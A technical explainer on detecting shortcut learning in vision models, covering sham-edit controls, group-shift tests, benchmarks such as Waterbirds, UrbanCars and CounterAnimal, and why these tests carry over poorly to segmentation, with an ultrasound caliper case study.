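*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies similar controls to models that answer questions about medical images. If every edited image has lost its lesion, a model can respond to the edit itself rather than to the missing lesion. The paper therefore adds edits of the same shape made with the same tool, edits in a ring around the lesion, and edits made with tools reserved for testing.

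A weaker control is to run the image through the editor with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 images and a model that answers questions about pictures. Removing an object shifted the probabilities of the model's answers by 0.061 more than this empty edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.081). An empty edit can underestimate the effect of editing traces, because the editor may leave fewer of them when it has no hole to fill.

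The natural sham edit for a background is to swap in another of the same kind, such as one lake for another. This also controls for any mismatch in lighting or scale between the object and its new scene. Pasting the object back onto its own background would not control for that mismatch.

The researcher must also check that the edit changed the cue and left the object unchanged. With cut-outs, the object's pixels should be identical in both copies. With generated edits, one can measure the differences inside and outside the intended region, as *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does, and reject an edit that changes too little inside or too much outside. In medical images, an expert should confirm that the signs of disease remain, because even a realistic edit can remove them.

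Repeating the test with a different editor also helps. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) regenerated all its images with a second inpainting model of a different design, and its main result persisted. If a cue's effect disappears when the editor changes, the original result probably came from traces the first editor left in the images.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs of waterbirds on water. She cuts out each bird and pastes it at the same position and size onto a different water scene, which is the sham edit, and onto a land scene. The counts below are invented:

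| Version | Predicted "waterbird" | Predicted "landbird" | Predictions changed from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 50 | – |
| Different water scene (sham) | 910 | 90 | 80 |
| Land scene | 720 | 280 | 250 |

Changing the background from water to land altered 25% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 23 points, from 95% to 72%. The sham edit, in which the new background was still water, lowered accuracy by 4 points. The change from water to land therefore accounts for 19 points, and cutting, pasting and the change of scene account for the other 4. Without the sham edit, she would report all 23 points as the effect of changing the background.

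She should compare the two edited copies of each bird rather than subtract the shares of changed predictions (25% − 8% = 17%), because some predictions may change under both edits. Suppose the prediction changes from "waterbird" on the new water scene to "landbird" on land for 205 birds, and the other way for 15. Then 22% of predictions differ between the copies, and the net loss is 205 − 15 = 190 "waterbird" predictions, or 19 percentage points.

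If b predictions go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the approximate 95% margin of error for a paired difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Here it is ±2.7 points. With the same accuracies on two separate sets of 1,000 birds, it would be ±3.3 points.

If the model had scored 75% on the sham copies, the change from water to land would account for just 3 of the 23 points.

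## When the test gives the wrong verdict on a classifier

A researcher who skipped the sham edit could blame the background for errors that mostly came from cutting and pasting. That would be a *false alarm*: the test points to a shortcut that the model does not use, or exaggerates one that it does. In a *false pass*, a model scores well but still relies on a shortcut. The common causes leave signs that a researcher can look for:

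| What goes wrong | Verdict | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare group's images are harder to classify | False alarm | A model trained on balanced data also does badly on them | Subtract that model's gap |
| Some labels in the group are wrong | False alarm | Errors cluster in a few species, on both backgrounds | Inspect the errors, correct the labels, score again |
| The model uses a cue that nobody named | False pass | Errors cluster on images that share some other property | Test several cues, separately and together |
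| The rare group's images are too alike | False pass | The score falls on new kinds of image from the same group | Change the group's contents between training and test |

### Mislabelled waterbirds

Jo and colleagues report that three of the species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are landbirds, an error that earlier work had pointed out. If a network correctly recognises one of these birds as a landbird, the test counts the answer as wrong. When the bird is pictured on land, this supposed error looks exactly like reliance on the background.

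Correcting the labels raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1% for group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, and from 90.8% to 95.1% for Jo and colleagues' method. Group DRO's worst-group error therefore fell from 9.4% to 5.9%, so the labels accounted for more than a third of it. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from training on correct labels and how much came from scoring against them.

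Errors on this scale can't explain why standard training failed, scoring 62.6% on the worst group with the original labels. They matter more when comparing remedies, because the best methods on Waterbirds differ by only two or three points, less than group DRO gained from the correction.

The bird photographs come with species names, so a researcher can list a model's errors by species. If a few species account for most of the errors and the model also misclassifies those birds on water, bad labels are a more likely cause than the background.

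### New species in the rare group

A good worst-group score shows that a model classifies the rare group's test images well, but these images normally resemble the group's training images. Jo and colleagues made the two differ. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as ducks, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. In their version of CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in the training set and wore glasses in the test set.

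The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. LISA trains on blends of images, while PDE starts with a balanced set and expands it in stages.

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, new species | CelebA, original | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
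| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The five methods score within two points of each other on the original Waterbirds test, but their scores spread over almost 15 points when the test uses new species. Someone choosing between LISA and group DRO by their original scores would have had little reason to expect that one would classify seabirds on land much better than the other.

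Two of the Waterbirds scores rise even though the test is harder. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the mislabelled species, presumably because the seabird-only test group contained few or none of them. With corrected labels, group DRO scores 94.1% on the original species and 91.7% on the new ones, so the label errors had hidden a small drop.

The much larger drops on CelebA are harder to interpret. The altered training set still contains men with glasses, but none of them are blond, so glasses on a man perfectly predict "not blond". A model could learn this cue and fail the new test even if it handled gender well. The scores may also be imprecise, since the original test set has only 180 blond men. PDE's score had a standard deviation of 11.2 points across three runs.

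Even so, the experiment is easy to adapt to any dataset with labels finer than the classes. One can remove a species from the rare group during training, test on that species, and compare its score with the score on the species that remained.

### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

A model can also pass because the researcher tested the wrong cue. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two cues. The label is whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. One cue is the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the other is an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

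Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both agree in 90.25% of images, only the background disagrees in 4.75%, only the object disagrees in 4.75%, and both disagree in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the paper's supplement, so both cues disagree with the label in only about 20.

Worst-group accuracy is a poor guide here because it usually reflects only the images in which neither the background nor the object matches the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues instead measure how far accuracy falls from its average at the training proportions when the background doesn't match, when the object doesn't match, and when neither does. Three simple rules illustrate what these measures add. The third is right 90% of the time regardless of the background or object.

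| Rule | Average accuracy | Drop, background disagrees | Drop, object disagrees | Drop, both disagree | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 95 | −5 | 95 | 0% |
| Object only | 95% | −5 | 95 | 95 | 0% |
| Car's shape only | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Suppose someone trains a model to ignore the background, and it switches to relying on the co-occurring object. Its average accuracy stays at 95% because the object predicts the label just as well. The model would pass a test that varied only the background, even though it still hasn't learned anything about cars.

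Li, Evtimov and colleagues found partial versions of this switch in many existing methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts. Reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. The size of the test set limits the precision of these measurements. Its 500 images are split equally over eight groups, so each of the two single-cue drops is measured on about 125 conflicting images, with a margin of error of ±7 points at 80% accuracy.

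They also found an unexpected cue in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. A standard ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those validation images correctly, compared with 76% of images overall.

To test for reliance on the watermark, the researchers placed a similar, transparent one on every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of that drop may be because the watermark covered the object, since the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. The 40-point rise in accuracy on cartons is more convincing, because covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise.

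Training on pictures repainted in other styles, which weakens texture as a cue, raised this gain from 40 points to 52. By that measure, suppressing texture increased reliance on the watermark. But the watermark then lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 before. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the change from 40 to 52 is a difference of only six carton images. This comparison alone is therefore weak evidence of the Whac-A-Mole effect.

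### Traces of the camera

The watermark is visible, but traces left by the camera may not be. Stojnić and colleagues, whose JPEG compression experiments came up earlier, looked for these traces by training a linear classifier on features from a range of frozen, pretrained vision networks. The classifier identified properties of the camera and its settings well above chance.

A network's features can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions, so the researchers ran a second test. They gave each network a photograph from one type of camera, such as a smartphone, and had it find a picture of the same subject from another type, such as a digital camera. In one version, the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the first photograph, and in the other they came from a different type. If the network ignored the camera, its success rate would be the same in both versions.

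To test whether training data creates this sensitivity, the researchers used about 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera metadata. Camera settings in these images vary with the topic. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers selected three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with a weak, normal or strong association between topic and camera settings (0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1). The networks trained on the strongest association were consistently the most sensitive to the camera.

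If most photographs of one class were taken with telephoto lenses, a classifier could use the traces the lens leaves on the object as a shortcut. A group-shift test with two kinds of background would miss this cue, because swapping the backgrounds doesn't remove the traces, and they predict the label equally well in every group.

Stojnić and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by blurring training images, changing their colours and turning some grey. They also trained a small extra layer to remove traces of JPEG compression from the features of trained networks, and this reduced sensitivity to other traces as well. They say this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result, but the two findings may be compatible. JPEG compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave fine-grained patterns in the pixels, so removing such patterns can weaken several cues at once, whereas learning to ignore an alley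 doesn't reduce a model's reliance on a fire hydrant.

### Looking for groups without cue labels

If nobody knows the cue, one can look for images that the model finds unusually hard. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, do this as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the ordinary class labels.
2. Within each class, send the training images that the network gets right to an "easy" branch and those it gets wrong to a "hard" branch.
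3. Treat the branches as new labels, such as "easy landbird" and "hard landbird". Add an output for each one and train these outputs with the rest of the network frozen, then train the whole network.
4. Repeat the split if it helps, up to three rounds of training in total. Merge a hard branch into its easy sibling if it has too few images, and stop if accuracy on the worst of the discovered groups falls clearly below its best value on validation images.
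5. Assign a new image to the branch with the highest score, which gives both its class and whether it resembles the easy or the hard training images.

The method assumes that the first network mostly follows the cue. Let ε be the probability that its prediction differs from what the cue suggests. If this probability is the same for aligned and conflicting images, the share of conflicting images among its errors is

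$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

At ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, conflicting images make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the training set. Their share of the errors drops quickly as the network relies less on the cue, to 50% at ε = 0.05 and about 17% at ε = 0.2. The network must also make some errors, so the first round of training has to stop before the network fits every image.

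On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch captured 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The easy branches kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land and 89.5% of the waterbirds on water. Conflicting images may still be a minority in the hard branches. At the training set's proportions, the hard landbird branch would contain about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 on land. CelebA's hard blond branch captured 73.3% of blond men, or about 1,020 at the training proportions, but could also contain up to 5,900 women.

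Someone looking through these branches might well notice the water, but would probably find it harder to notice that gender was the cue in CelebA. The method finds images that are hard for the network, but images can also be hard because they are blurred, mislabelled or unusual. Garg and colleagues note that the method fails when the conflicting images are themselves easy to learn, so an empty hard branch is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

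Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. Finding many errors in a group doesn't show whether one cue caused them, several did, or the model lacked evidence for the right answer. To show where in an image a cue may matter, their method compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the cue. For each image, it maps how much each region contributed to each network's prediction. If the same regions contribute strongly to the predictions of both the network under test and the cue predictor, beyond what the balanced network explains, those regions probably contain the shortcut. The method then groups images with similar maps, which can show that a known cue affects predictions through different regions in different images. It requires cue labels,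 so it cannot find an unknown cue.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches the network's features instead. It collects images of different classes that receive the same prediction, such as waterbirds and landbirds that the network classifies as waterbirds, and looks for a small set of directions in the features that is enough to produce that prediction for all of them. These directions could represent water or a pattern of pixels too subtle for anyone to label. They could also represent a duck-like bill on a landbird, which would be a misreading of the core features. A researcher still has to work out what the directions represent, because the method outputs them only as vectors.

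These methods are most useful for suggesting candidate cues. Once someone has looked at the hard images and suspects a cue, an edited-pair test can show whether changing that cue affects the prediction.

### Five remedies with scarce data

The studies above had enough rare images to check whether the discovered groups were right. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five methods on synthetic and real datasets to see how well they correct a biased model when such images are scarce. They made two versions of each dataset, one with the cue distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

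Two of the methods were group DRO and retraining the last layer. The other three use techniques developed to explain a model's predictions:

- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but fine-tunes the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates edited images and adds them to the training set to break the association between cue and label.

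All of these methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore ran each of the other four twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy maps the regions behind each prediction and clusters the maps, so that a person can label a whole cluster at once.

The three explanation-based methods generally outperformed the other two, and CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. But Bender also led the paper that introduced CFKD, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Bender and colleagues also applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training, so its results may be weak evidence of how well it prevents a shortcut.

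The claim that an automatic tool can replace manual group labels was less well supported. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small, which is when a developer would most need it. Having so few rare validation images made choosing between models unreliable. With five such images, one more correct answer raises the measured accuracy on them by 20 points, so a developer could easily choose a model that scored higher by chance.

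### CLIP and the polar bear on grass

The correlations in web training data are usually unknown. CLIP models train on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, and some of these datasets are not public. Nobody can calculate ρ for every possible cue, and training a balanced reference model would be extremely expensive.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tried to find the cues from the errors. They built a test set called CounterAnimal in four steps:

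1. Collect 300 to 800 photographs of each of a range of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.
2. Remove photographs that are mislabelled, damaged, unclear or show more than one kind of animal.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky.
4. Run one CLIP model on the photographs and keep the animals for which its accuracy differs by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the "easy" group and the one with the lowest becomes the "hard" group.

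The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The researchers then tested other CLIP models, each choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. In the table, the letters in a model's name give its size, from B (smallest) to bigG (largest), and the number gives the width of its image patches in pixels. Accuracy is in per cent.

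| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to select the images | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

The model used to select the images shows the largest drop, as expected. But every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues list also does worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points, so the difference isn't specific to that model.

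Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and carefully filtered training data reduce the problem, while more data alone does not. The conclusion about size depends on whether one measures the absolute or relative increase in errors. From the easy to the hard group, the error rate rises from 30.9% to 54.4% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and from 14.6% to 29.7% for its ViT-L/14. The larger model's error rate rises by fewer percentage points, but it doubles, while the smaller model's grows by a factor of about 1.8.

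The most surprising claim was that models trained only on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, says without qualification that ImageNet models "are more robust than CLIPs", but the paper limits this claim to the correlations that CounterAnimal captures.

The limit matters because the images were selected using a CLIP model. Suppose two models are equally prone to shortcuts, and each loses 20 points on its own random third of the animals when the background changes. If a researcher keeps only the animals on which the first model loses accuracy, the first model's average drop is 20 points. The second model loses accuracy on only about a third of those animals, so its average drop is about 7 points. Selecting with the second model would reverse the ranking.

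Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately built the dataset around CLIP's weaknesses. They point out that researchers had designed earlier tests around the failures of ImageNet models, which favored CLIP and gave it a reputation for robustness. This is a good reason to distrust the earlier comparison, but the new one is still biased against CLIP.

Later papers questioned whether the background causes the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal with and without a method that separates the object from its background. The gap stayed at around 10% for one model and 6% for another either way, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) blocked out regions of the images to see which affected the predictions. It attributed the drops to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar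 species. For example, a vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. The paper also proposed a benchmark, COVAR, that varies such factors systematically.

Class names may also affect the result. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers but did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with text inside images. The ImageNet name for a polar bear is "ice bear". CLIP compares the image with that name, so a snowy background might help it even if its training data contained no more photographs of polar bears on snow than on grass.

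CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models recognise some animals less well in some kinds of photograph, but not that the background is the cause. A more direct test of the background's effect would be to paste the same bears onto snow and onto grass, and also onto a second snowy scene to control for the effect of the editing itself.

### When the cue is good evidence

Someone could also object that CLIP is right to use the snow. Most bears on snow may well be polar bears, and a model that ignored this would throw away information.

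The objection is mathematically sound. In Colored MNIST, the most accurate rule for the training mix followed the colour whenever colour and digit disagreed. The same applies to landbirds and waterbirds if the two are equally common and a bird's background indicates the right class 95% of the time and its shape 90%. If the errors of the two cues are independent, the background is right in about 68% of the cases where they disagree.

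But this answer depends on the background continuing to match the bird 95% of the time. If they matched only 80% of the time, the background would be right in just 31% of disagreements, and the best rule would follow the shape. Stojnić and colleagues write that whether a shortcut is harmful depends on whether the correlation is stable. For example, surgical ink around a skin lesion predicts cancer well when the photographs come from doctors who have already examined the patient, but it would be useless in an app that people used before seeing a doctor.

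The right verdict also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to camera and processing traces partly explains why some networks are good at telling AI-generated images from photographs. Those traces are a distraction when recognising a dog, but they are part of what distinguishes generated images from photographs.

Someone who knows roughly how often the cue will hold can use the group scores to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose model A scores 99% on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones, while model B scores 92% and 90%. If a fraction r of the images in use are aligned, model A is more accurate when

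$$0.99r + 0.60(1-r) > 0.92r + 0.90(1-r),$$

which means when r is above about 81%. At the 95% of the Waterbirds training set, model A wins by 97.1% to 91.9%. In a place where half the birds were on the "wrong" background, it would lose by 79.5% to 91%.

This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a conflicting case is much worse than missing an aligned one, as it might be for a patient whose cancer nobody has marked with ink, model B can be the better choice even when r is well above 81%.

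## Why the test carries over poorly to segmentation

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong. In the tests so far, each image had one cue value, and changing that value did not change the correct label. In segmentation, all of these conditions can fail. A mask may be partly right, and one image may contain several cue values. The background may also have its own labels, so changing it may change the correct answer.

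### Different errors, same overlap score

Suppose a landbird covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph. Model A labels 200 of them "waterbird", and model B labels 200 of them "background". Both label the other 800 correctly, and neither labels any pixel outside the bird as a bird.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "landbird" | 800 | 800 |
| Labelled "waterbird" | 200 | 0 |
| Labelled "background" | 0 | 200 |
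| Landbird IoU | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| IoU with the two bird classes merged | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Model A traced the bird perfectly but misidentified part of it, as would be expected if water behind the bird had influenced the model. Model B missed part of the bird. Landbird IoU is the same for both because each mistake adds 200 false negatives.

Scoring all the bird classes as one class distinguishes the two models. Achara and colleagues report this merged score as class-agnostic foreground IoU. It doesn't depend on which kind of bird the model named, so model A would get full marks if nobody also checked the class scores.

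Averaging IoU over the classes still doesn't show whether a model confuses the two kinds of bird. If we add a second photograph with 1,000 waterbird pixels, which both models label correctly, and pool the pixels, model A's 200 false "waterbird" pixels lower its waterbird IoU to 1,000/1,200, or 0.83. Its mean IoU is then 0.82, while model B's is 0.90. But a third model that mislabels 200 landbird pixels and 167 waterbird pixels as background also has a mean of 0.82, even though it never labels one kind of bird as the other.

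Averaging IoU over images also hides whether a model outlined the birds badly or named them wrongly. Suppose one model names ten birds correctly but misses a fifth of each, so its IoU is 0.80 on every photograph. Another outlines all ten perfectly but gives two the wrong name, so it scores 1 on eight photographs and 0 on two, and its mean is also 0.80. If these photographs were the conflicting group and both models scored 0.95 on the aligned group, both would show a gap of 15 points, even though only the second made the kind of mistake the bird test was designed to find.

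Achara and colleagues count the misnamed pixels directly instead of reducing each mask to a single answer and counting the birds that the model names correctly. They do this because they found masks in which part of a landbird was labelled "waterbird" and the rest "landbird", and any rule for calling such a mask right or wrong needs an arbitrary threshold.

### When the background has labels too

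In the segmentation version of Waterbirds, land and water share one "background" class, so replacing a lake with a forest doesn't change the correct mask. Many segmentation tasks have no such catch-all class. ADE20K, a standard dataset, has 150 classes covering both objects and "stuff" such as sky and water. *GramLoop* (2026) uses it to test a method for making segmentation more robust.

Suppose such a model segments a boat on a lake, and a researcher replaces the lake with a car park. The correct label of every former water pixel has changed. A model whose output stayed the same, as counterfactual invariance requires, would now be wrong about most of the picture. The requirement makes sense only for the pixels of the boat:

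$$f_i(X(z)) = f_i(X(z')) \quad \text{for every pixel } i \text{ in the boat},$$

where f_i is the label that the model gives to pixel i.

An average over classes can also produce a false alarm. If the boat's IoU is 0.80 in both pictures, but the model scores 0.95 on water and 0.60 on the car park, the mean falls from about 0.88 to 0.70. It falls because the car park is harder to segment than the water, even though the model segments the boat equally well in both pictures.

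Common robustness tests avoid the difficulty by corrupting images in ways that preserve every label. The ADE20K test in *GramLoop* applies 15 such corruptions, each at five levels of severity. These tests are useful for other purposes, but they leave the association between boats and water intact, because a blurred boat is still on water.

With 150 classes, it's also unclear which region is the cue. A model may use the water to help recognise the boat and the boat to help recognise the water, so the same region can be a cue for one set of pixels and the core feature for another.

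### Cues that vary within an image

In a group-shift test, each image needs a single cue value to be placed in a group. Achara and colleagues had to construct this value for their second dataset, photographs of cats and dogs from COCO, a large collection with masks for everyday objects. The cue was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, but the annotations describe regions, such as a wall or some grass, rather than whole scenes. They therefore sorted the region classes into indoor and outdoor lists, added up the area of each kind in an image, and assigned a value only if there was enough evidence and one kind clearly dominated.

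Dropping photographs with unclear surroundings excluded 15% of the total, including 24% of those with cats. A cat on a windowsill with a garden behind the glass, for example, has both kinds of surroundings. Excluding these photographs gives clean groups, but a segmentation model in use will have to handle such images.

Other cues can't be summarised by one group label per image. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) divides large medical images into patches and classifies each patch as tumour or not. The cue is how much tissue a patch contains. One image can have patches with a lot of tissue and patches with very little, so the image doesn't belong to a single group. The cue is also continuous, so defining groups requires choosing a threshold.

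Position is a more extreme case, because every image has a centre and a border. *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026), which segments scans of the spinal cord, warns that its network could learn that grey matter is usually in the middle of the picture without learning what grey matter looks like. To prevent this, it strongly transforms the training images so that the anatomy appears in different places.

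Whole-image scores change little when a segmentation model relies on pixel position as a cue. Suppose a skin lesion covers 1,000 pixels, 100 of them near the border of the photograph, and a model labels every pixel near the border "background" and all others correctly. It misses all 100 lesion pixels where the cue conflicts with the correct label but still scores an IoU of 0.90.

The groups therefore have to consist of pixels, such as lesion pixels near the border. This makes the sample look larger than it is. A model tends to get neighbouring pixels right or wrong together, so 100,000 border pixels from 20 photographs are much closer to 20 independent observations than to 100,000.

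### Do masks protect against shortcuts?

Segmentation models arguably shouldn't need this test. In an old and probably untrue story, the army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, and the network learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. The weather might help predict whether a photograph contains a tank, but not which pixels belong to the tank, so a segmentation model that relied on it would produce visibly wrong masks.

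Experiments give this idea some support. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where the drain used to treat the condition is a well-known cue. The training labels varied in how precisely they located the collapse. On an AUC measuring robustness to the cue, models trained on yes-or-no labels scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Those trained on boxes around the affected area scored 0.72, and those trained on masks scored 0.82. For melanoma, models trained on masks scored 0.73, while those trained on yes-or-no labels again did worse than guessing.

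Saab and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the drain's pixels are labelled. With one label per X-ray, those pixels are part of an image labelled "collapsed lung". With a mask, they are labelled "not collapsed lung" even when the patient has a collapsed lung. As the labels locate the disease more precisely, the drain becomes less predictive of them.

The analysis makes an assumption that matters here. If S_ij = 1 means that pixel (i, j) belongs to the cue and Y_ij = 1 means that it belongs to the disease, then

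$$P(S_{ij} = 1 \mid Y_{ij} = 1) = 0,$$

so the cue and the disease never overlap. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that real drains can overlap the collapsed area a little. The analysis also models each pixel's brightness as depending only on what is at that pixel, whereas a segmentation network looks at the surroundings too. A drain on one side of the image could still make it readier to mark collapsed lung on the other.

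Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, tested the idea on artificial images of coloured shapes. The task was to say whether an image contained a navy blue circle, and in training a pink square increasingly accompanied the circle. When they removed this association in the test images, the segmentation model still did well. In another experiment, they restricted where the circle appeared in training, and the segmentation model again performed better than the classifier on test images where the circle could appear anywhere.

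These models only had to decide whether the circle was present. The researchers counted a mask as a "yes" if it contained enough positive pixels, so a model could leave out part of the circle and still pass. Masks can also help with classification. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* used them to isolate objects before classifying them, and reached 100% accuracy on UrbanCars, the dataset with two cues. But this doesn't show that a model that produces masks is itself free of shortcuts.

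In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) point out that the argument covers only false positives, where the model would have to get the shape it draws from the cue. A model that can trace an organ well can still use a cue to decide whether to trace it. When the cue is missing, such a model leaves out some or all of the organ, which is a false negative.

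### Calipers on ultrasound scans

Lin and colleagues found their first example in ultrasound scans from late pregnancy. When a sonographer finds a good view of, say, the baby's head, she freezes the picture, adds text, and places calipers, small markers that show where she is measuring. Training archives are full of these marked pictures. But a model might help the sonographer by highlighting organs during a live scan, before she has added any marks.

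The marks differ between views, so a model can use them to tell which structures to expect. They may also help it outline those structures, because calipers go at the ends of the structure being measured. Calipers therefore overlap or touch the target, whereas Saab and colleagues assumed that the drain does not.

The researchers trained a segmentation network on 80% of a set of 3,775 images showing 13 anatomical structures in four views, and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They scored it on the original test images and on copies from which they had removed the marks. The table gives the mean Dice score per image, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its standard deviation:

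| View | With marks | Marks removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 76.97 ± 5.10 | 70.85 ± 8.24 | 6.12 |
| Abdomen | 82.06 ± 6.60 | 78.85 ± 7.72 | 3.21 |
| Femur | 93.82 ± 1.79 | 91.84 ± 4.87 | 1.98 |
| Cervix | 76.29 ± 4.05 | 71.81 ± 4.86 | 4.48 |

The drops are about as large as the standard deviations, but a standard deviation describes how much the scores vary from image to image, and the mean of many images is much more certain. If the roughly 378 test images were split equally among the views, the margin of error on the drop would be about ±2 points for the head and ±1 for the femur, so chance in the choice of images could not easily explain either drop. These margins treat the two versions as separate sets of images. Since the images are paired, the mean and spread of the change in each image would have been more informative.

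The spread increased in every view when the marks were removed, most clearly for the femur. This suggests that removing the marks hurt some images much more than others. A drop of a few points in the average could therefore include serious failures on some images.

Lin and colleagues interpret the drops as failures to segment, but Dice can't confirm this. Dice, like IoU, would fall whether the network omitted a structure, marked only part of it, or labeled it as one of the other twelve.

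### Did the inpainting lower the scores?

Lin and colleagues removed the marks by inpainting, using a method from *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The method selects yellow pixels, enlarges the selected area slightly and replaces what is inside it. Mikolaj and colleagues compared six ways of filling the area, including black boxes, noise, interpolation from neighbouring pixels and two neural networks, and reported that several left visible traces of where the marks had been.

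The network may therefore have done worse partly because of these traces, which it had never seen in training, or because the marks had covered anatomy that the filling could not restore. A sham edit, such as inpainting unmarked patches of the same size in each scan, would have measured part of this effect. *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025) states that a related technique preserves the local texture of an ultrasound scan and adds no artificial patterns that could bias a model. That may be true, but these scans would still need their own control.

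Using scans that never had marks would avoid inpainting, but those scans tend to be of lower quality because sonographers mark the pictures they intend to use. Mikolaj and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the view in a scan, and it was right for 97.0% of marked scans and 85.6% of unmarked ones. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, head scans averaged 3.76 with marks and 2.92 without. Poor quality can't explain the whole gap in accuracy, though, because training on inpainted scans raised accuracy on the unmarked ones to as much as 93.8%.

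Lin and colleagues have better evidence from 110 screen recordings of examinations at one hospital. The recordings show the sonographer freezing the picture and then adding text and calipers. Her routine work produces two real images of the same scan, one without marks and one with them.

They compared the network's masks at the beginning and end of this process, using Dice to measure how well the two masks agreed. A second network, trained on inpainted scans, served as the remedy:

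| View | Trained on marked scans | Trained on inpainted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 89.07 ± 14.9 | 98.39 ± 1.3 |
| Abdomen | 94.75 ± 12.6 | 98.53 ± 1.9 |
| Femur | 91.51 ± 19.6 | 95.38 ± 8.9 |
| Cervix | 82.42 ± 10.1 | 97.00 ± 1.2 |

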